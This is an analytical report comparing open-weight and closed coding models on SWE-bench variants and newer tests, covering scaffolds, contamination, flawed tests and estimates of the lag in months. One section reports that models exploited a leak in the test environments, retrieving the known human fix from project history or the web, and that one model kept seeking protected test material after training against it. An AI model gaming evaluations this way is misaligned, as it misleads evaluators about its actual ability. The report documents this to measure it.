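Scores for some newer models vary less with the scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a harder test, compared open-weight models in three scaffolds. The best and worst scores differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored above 95% in all three scaffolds, which leaves little room for differences.

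### Issues newer than the models

All the scores so far come from tasks that were public long before the models' training. SWE-rebench, which Nebius's researchers also run, uses newer tasks. A program continually collects recently resolved issues from active Python projects on GitHub, builds a test environment for each and filters out those that don't work. If an issue appeared before a model's release, the leaderboard marks that model's result as possibly contaminated, meaning that the training data may have included the task or its solution.

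Every model uses the same simple scaffold and prompts, with a context window of up to 128,000 tokens, and attempts each task five times. Until early 2026, each attempt was also limited to 80 turns. Because the tasks are collected automatically, some are badly described or even impossible, and the researchers warn that this alone may make scores look lower than on SWE-bench Verified.

Qwen3-Coder scored much lower on 49 tasks from September 2025, two months after its release. It resolved 36.3% in OpenHands at 100 turns and 35.5% at 500. Nebius gives an error of 1.6 points for the first figure, but that covers only the variation between runs. With so few tasks, the sampling error is about seven points, but the fall from 64.7% to 36.3% is still far too large to be chance.

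Contamination or harder tasks could cause such a fall. Scores also fell for the other open-weight models that Nebius tested, with GLM-4.5 going from 64.4% to 33.8%. One of Nebius's training experiments suggests that difficulty explains a good part of the drop. The researchers trained an older Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, on successful runs by Qwen3-Coder, after removing every issue and every project in SWE-bench Verified from the training data. This raised the model's score by 14.7 points on Verified but only 5.8 on the September tasks. The extra training can't have taught it the Verified answers, so the smaller gain on fresh tasks probably reflects harder or flawed tasks, along with the noise in a set of only 49 tasks. The original model may still have seen the Verified tasks earlier.

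The gaps between models are therefore more informative than the drop. SWE-rebench's leaderboard notes (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, resolved 36.3% of tasks in September 2025, the same as Qwen3-Coder. Sonnet 4.5 solved 55.1% of tasks (27) at least once in five attempts, the best result that month, compared with 44.8% (22) for Qwen3-Coder. But the closed models used SWE-rebench's scaffold and Qwen3-Coder used OpenHands, which may have helped it. Doubling GPT-5's turn limit raised its score only to 38.3%.

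Kimi K2 resolved 34.6% of the August 2025 tasks, and Moonshot's September update of the model resolved 42.3%. That is a gain of nearly eight points, compared with about three on SWE-bench Verified, where Yang and colleagues list the update at 69.2%. But the August tasks are older than the update, so its result counts as possibly contaminated under SWE-rebench's rule. SWE-rebench also tested Sonnet 4 in these months, but its notes cover only the model's cost, and it removed the model from the leaderboard in January 2026, so there is no direct comparison between Sonnet 4 and either Chinese model on the new tasks.

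On 57 tasks from February 2026, using the same scaffold, Sonnet 4.5 resolved 60.0% and Qwen3-Coder 44.7%, a gap of 15 points or about nine tasks. In OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified, the gap was eight to ten points, taking Nebius's figures for Qwen3-Coder and the Qwen team's for Sonnet 4.5. The choice of scaffold could explain most of the difference, because the February scaffold was a simple one, and in simple scaffolds Sonnet 4.5 was probably already 11 to 15 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination could also have contributed, but 57 tasks are too few to tell.

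### Broader tests

On other benchmarks, Qwen3-Coder scored close to some closed models from mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B* lists its results alongside those of models that OpenAI, Google and xAI released that June and July, but includes no Claude model. Qwen3-Coder scored 27% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0, level with xAI's model and six points behind Google's. On GSO, which tests how well models can make software run faster, it scored 5%, against 4% for Google's model. It came last of the four on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with 41% against 46 to 58% for the others.

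In *SWE-Compass*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested Sonnet 4, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder on 2,000 tasks in ten programming languages. The tasks are far broader than those in SWE-bench Verified and include fixing bugs, adding features, speeding up code, writing tests and setting up software. Some come from existing benchmarks, so this isn't a test on fresh material. In SWE-agent, Sonnet 4 scored 31.8% overall, Qwen3-Coder 27.2% and the September version of K2 22.7%. GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly below K2.

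Sonnet 4 resolved 24.5% of the bug-fixing tasks, the kind that makes up most of SWE-bench Verified, while Qwen3-Coder resolved 20.3% and K2 12.7%. K2 fixed about half as many bugs as Sonnet 4, although Moonshot's scores on Verified had put even the older version of K2 within seven points of it. On tasks that involved building new features, Qwen3-Coder was slightly ahead of Sonnet 4, with 17.9% against 16.5%.

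Xu and colleagues also had Sonnet 4 classify 600 failed runs from each of three models. It classified 42% of Qwen3-Coder's failures as incomplete fixes or fixes that broke something else, compared with 33% of its own. The comparison may be biased because Sonnet 4 was judging its own failures.

They then repeated the test in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, without K2. Sonnet 4 rose slightly to 32.9%, while Qwen3-Coder fell to 21.9%, widening the gap from under five points to 11. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder scored 21.6%, almost as much as the version 16 times its size, which suggests that the large model's low score was due more to the tool than to the difficulty of the programming.

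## From September 2025: flaws in the benchmark, and the gap on newer tests

In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported a flaw in SWE-bench Verified that could have raised any score on it. The test environments contained later parts of each project's history, sometimes including the human fix, which an agent could find by searching. The report included examples from runs of Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder.

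The SWE-bench team called this repository-history leak an ordinary bug. The team's code for hiding later history had missed some of it. Team members said that only recent models had started to use the leak, in a small fraction of runs, and they released corrected environments. But the first search for affected runs was quick, and there was no automatic way to check old runs, so the effect on the July 2025 scores is unknown.

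### How much the leak was worth

The most direct measurement on Verified comes from another open-weight model. Its developer, IQuestLab, first reported 81.4%, then retested it in the corrected environment and got 76.2%, or 26 fewer tasks, according to *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of the model. But *SWE-Master* (2026), a report on another open-weight model, describes slightly lower scores with access to the history than without it, because the model made poor use of what it could look up.

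Two newer tests had the same problem. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the clean-up code had worked only for Python projects, so SWE-bench Multilingual still leaked. They ran eight models in one scaffold on its 300 tasks, before and after closing the leak. No model scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 lost 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. They ran each model only once in each condition, so the 2.0-point drop, which is six tasks, could be noise.

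SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks, also leaked. An Amazon study, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), estimated that the leak raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain for the coding-tool company Cursor, reported larger drops in scores when Cursor closed off most of the web as well as the history.

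| Model | Weights | Test | Before | After | Drop (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder-V1 | open | Verified | 81.4% | 76.2% | 5.2 | *IQuest-Coder-V1* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | Multilingual | – | – | 8.0 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | Multilingual | – | – | 5.0 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | closed | Multilingual, web also closed | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | Jain |
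| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | closed | Multilingual, web also closed | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 | Jain |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | closed | Multilingual, web also closed | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 | Jain |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | closed | Pro, web also closed | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 | Jain |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | closed | Pro, web also closed | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 | Jain |

Cursor's audit found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs on Pro, mostly from the web. But its score fell by only about a sixth when Cursor blocked those sources, so it could solve most of the same tasks without looking up the fix.

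In the one direct comparison, by Zheng and colleagues, closing the leak lowered Opus 4.7's score by three points more than Kimi K2.6's. Leaky tests may therefore slightly favour the best closed models. But the drops differ by far more than three points between one closed model and another. They seem to depend on how often a model searches for an existing fix, which training can encourage in any model. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes such searches becoming more common during training until Alibaba blocked them. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the same trend in an experiment with an older Alibaba model. During training, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 learned to look for protected test material, and *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a blog article, reports that the behaviour persisted on SWE-Bench Pro even after Z.ai had trained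 against it.

The models of mid-2025 probably gained less than the newest ones, though even the newer Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing in Cursor's tests. Still, IQuest-Coder gained five points on Verified itself, so a gain nearly as large as K2's 6.9-point gap to Sonnet 4 was possible.

### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them were flawed, typically because the tests rejected correct solutions. A test might require a function name that the issue never mentioned.

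Because OpenAI picked hard tasks, 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. Suppose that neither Kimi K2 nor Sonnet 4 solved any of them in July 2025. Without those tasks, their scores would have been

$$\frac{329}{418} \approx 78.7\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{363.5}{418} \approx 87.0\%$$

The gap would have grown from 6.9 to 8.3 points, even though the same number of tasks would separate the models. Flaws that stop every model equally therefore make the gap between the leading models look smaller than it is.

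Newer models pass most of the flawed tasks. Gupta and colleagues measured 96.6% for Claude Opus 5.0, an average of 17 failures in 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 65 of the 82 flawed ones on average. A flawed test still accepts some solutions, and a model can sometimes guess or remember what the developers chose. OpenAI found that leading closed models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from memory.

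*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) describes a different test of memory, in which two Claude models had to find the files that the human fix had changed, using so little information that this should have been logically impossible. The models were six times better at it on Verified than on comparison data. This is good evidence that they had seen the material, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

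Neither study tested open-weight models, so the results can't show which side contamination favours. There is little reason to think that open-weight models are less contaminated, since their developers train on the same public code. Alibaba removed tasks that overlapped with benchmarks when it trained Qwen3-Coder-Next, but current versions of Django and SymPy contain the fixes for the benchmark's tasks, so a company that trains on public code can hardly avoid them all. By September 2026 a DeepSeek model was among those scoring 96 to 97% on Verified, so at least one Chinese developer's model was passing most of the flawed tasks too.

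### Would the maintainers accept the patches?

In March 2026 METR published a study of a different weakness, that a patch can pass the tests and still be unfit to use. METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by GPT-5 and four Claude models, including Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and decided whether they would merge it or ask for changes.

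The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted. They approved only 68%, so METR used that as the baseline. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24 points below the score from the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, others broke unrelated code, and some didn't fix the reported problem. METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on ability, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review.

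The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether it had done so. With only 27 tasks, the true rate in METR's sample could still be as high as about 19%.

METR tested no open-weight models, so they might do better or worse than closed ones in such a review. Among the closed models, GPT-5's patches had considerably more code-quality problems than Claude's. There is only weak reason to expect a larger gap between open and closed models. Moonshot and Alibaba trained their models on whether patches passed tests, which doesn't reward readable code, but developers of closed models may well train in much the same way.

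### The gap on harder tests

Alibaba's comparison from early 2026 is one of the cleaner ones because the Qwen team ran every model itself and removed the later history from the test environments.

| Test | Scaffold | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent | 73.2% | 78.2% | 5.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-agent | 63.7% | 71.7% | 8.0 |
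| SWE-bench Multilingual | mini-SWE-agent | 62.3% | 71.8% | 9.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-agent | 47.3% | 51.6% | 4.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 42.8% | 50.2% | 7.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus 2, each model's better format | 49.4% | 58.4% | 9.0 |

Kimi and Claude had both improved a good deal since July. The five-point gap on Verified was a little smaller than K2's gap to Sonnet 4 in July, and the gaps on most of the other tests were larger. The gap wasn't consistently wider on harder tests, and the smallest gap in the table is on SWE-Bench Pro.

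Gupta and colleagues later ran two of the mid-2025 models, Qwen3-Coder and Sonnet 4, five times each in a scaffold adapted slightly to each model family. Qwen3-Coder averaged 67.6% on Verified and 38.9% on SWE-Bench Pro, while Sonnet 4 averaged 72.0% and 44.3%. Qwen3-Coder therefore trailed by about four points on Verified and five on SWE-Bench Pro, rather than the one point in Alibaba's launch table. Of the 17 published Verified scores they checked, Alibaba's 69.6% for Qwen3-Coder was the only one above the range they measured.

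Their SWE-Bench Pro results may be inflated, because they come from environments with the leak. In these runs, the small open-weight Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 57.8%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6. Alibaba had reported 42.7% for the same model with the leak closed. The leak probably explains part of this 15-point difference, but Gupta and colleagues estimated a much smaller effect, and the scaffold may account for much of the rest.

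Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a different problem. The official test limits memory and running time, and removing those limits raises scores by roughly 5 to 10%. Most developers publish scores with the limits in place, but Alibaba publishes scores without them, so comparing announced scores makes the gap look smaller than it is.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. Three days later, it stopped taking new subscriptions because of high demand, according to Krywko (2026) in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot released the model's weights on 27 July.

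Deep-SWE, a benchmark from the company DataCurve, has 113 tasks that need much larger code changes than those in SWE-bench Verified or SWE-Bench Pro. (It is unrelated to Together AI's model DeepSWE.) Gupta and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat its published score in their scaffold, and that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B matched its own. So the published scores for these two open-weight models don't seem inflated, though this check doesn't rank them against closed models.

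On broader tests, K3 came close to the best closed models. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and command-line work in its Intelligence Index. K3 scored 57 on the index in September, within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at about a fifth of the cost, according to Cross (2026), in *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*. By early December, K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, as EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported. A revision of the index between the two dates may explain part of the wider gap. New closed models probably explain the rest, since the model K3 nearly matched had come out at least a month before it.

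Government testers at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute found a much wider gap in hacking when they assessed K3 in July. In one test, a model has to turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Finding and exploiting bugs takes some of the same skills as fixing them, but these scores don't measure ordinary software engineering.

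### Estimates in months

Several groups have converted the gap into time. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a simple formula. If an open-weight model comes out on date $D$ with an index score of $S$, its lag is

$$\text{lag} = D - T(S)$$

where $T(S)$ is the date on which a closed model first scored at least $S$. GLM-5.2, for instance, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index in June 2026 and matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 at that point. The formula ignores those nine points, so a model can have a short lag and still be well behind the best closed model.

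Epoch AI has estimated the lag with its own general index. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly between October 2025 and June 2026. The AI Security Institute and Epoch AI have made separate estimates for hacking skills, reported respectively in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

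| Published | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | general ability | 3 months (7 index points) | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | general ability | 4 months (8 index points) | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | general ability, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| August 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
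| December 2026 | general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro only | 93 days | EconoTimes |

The estimates of the lag in general ability are similar, at three to four months, even though they use different indexes. Epoch AI compares its eight-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a model a few months behind can be noticeably weaker. The lag in hacking is longer, perhaps because those tests require many correct steps in a row. Large programming jobs also require this, so the lag on them may be longer than the general estimates too, but none of these estimates covers software engineering alone.
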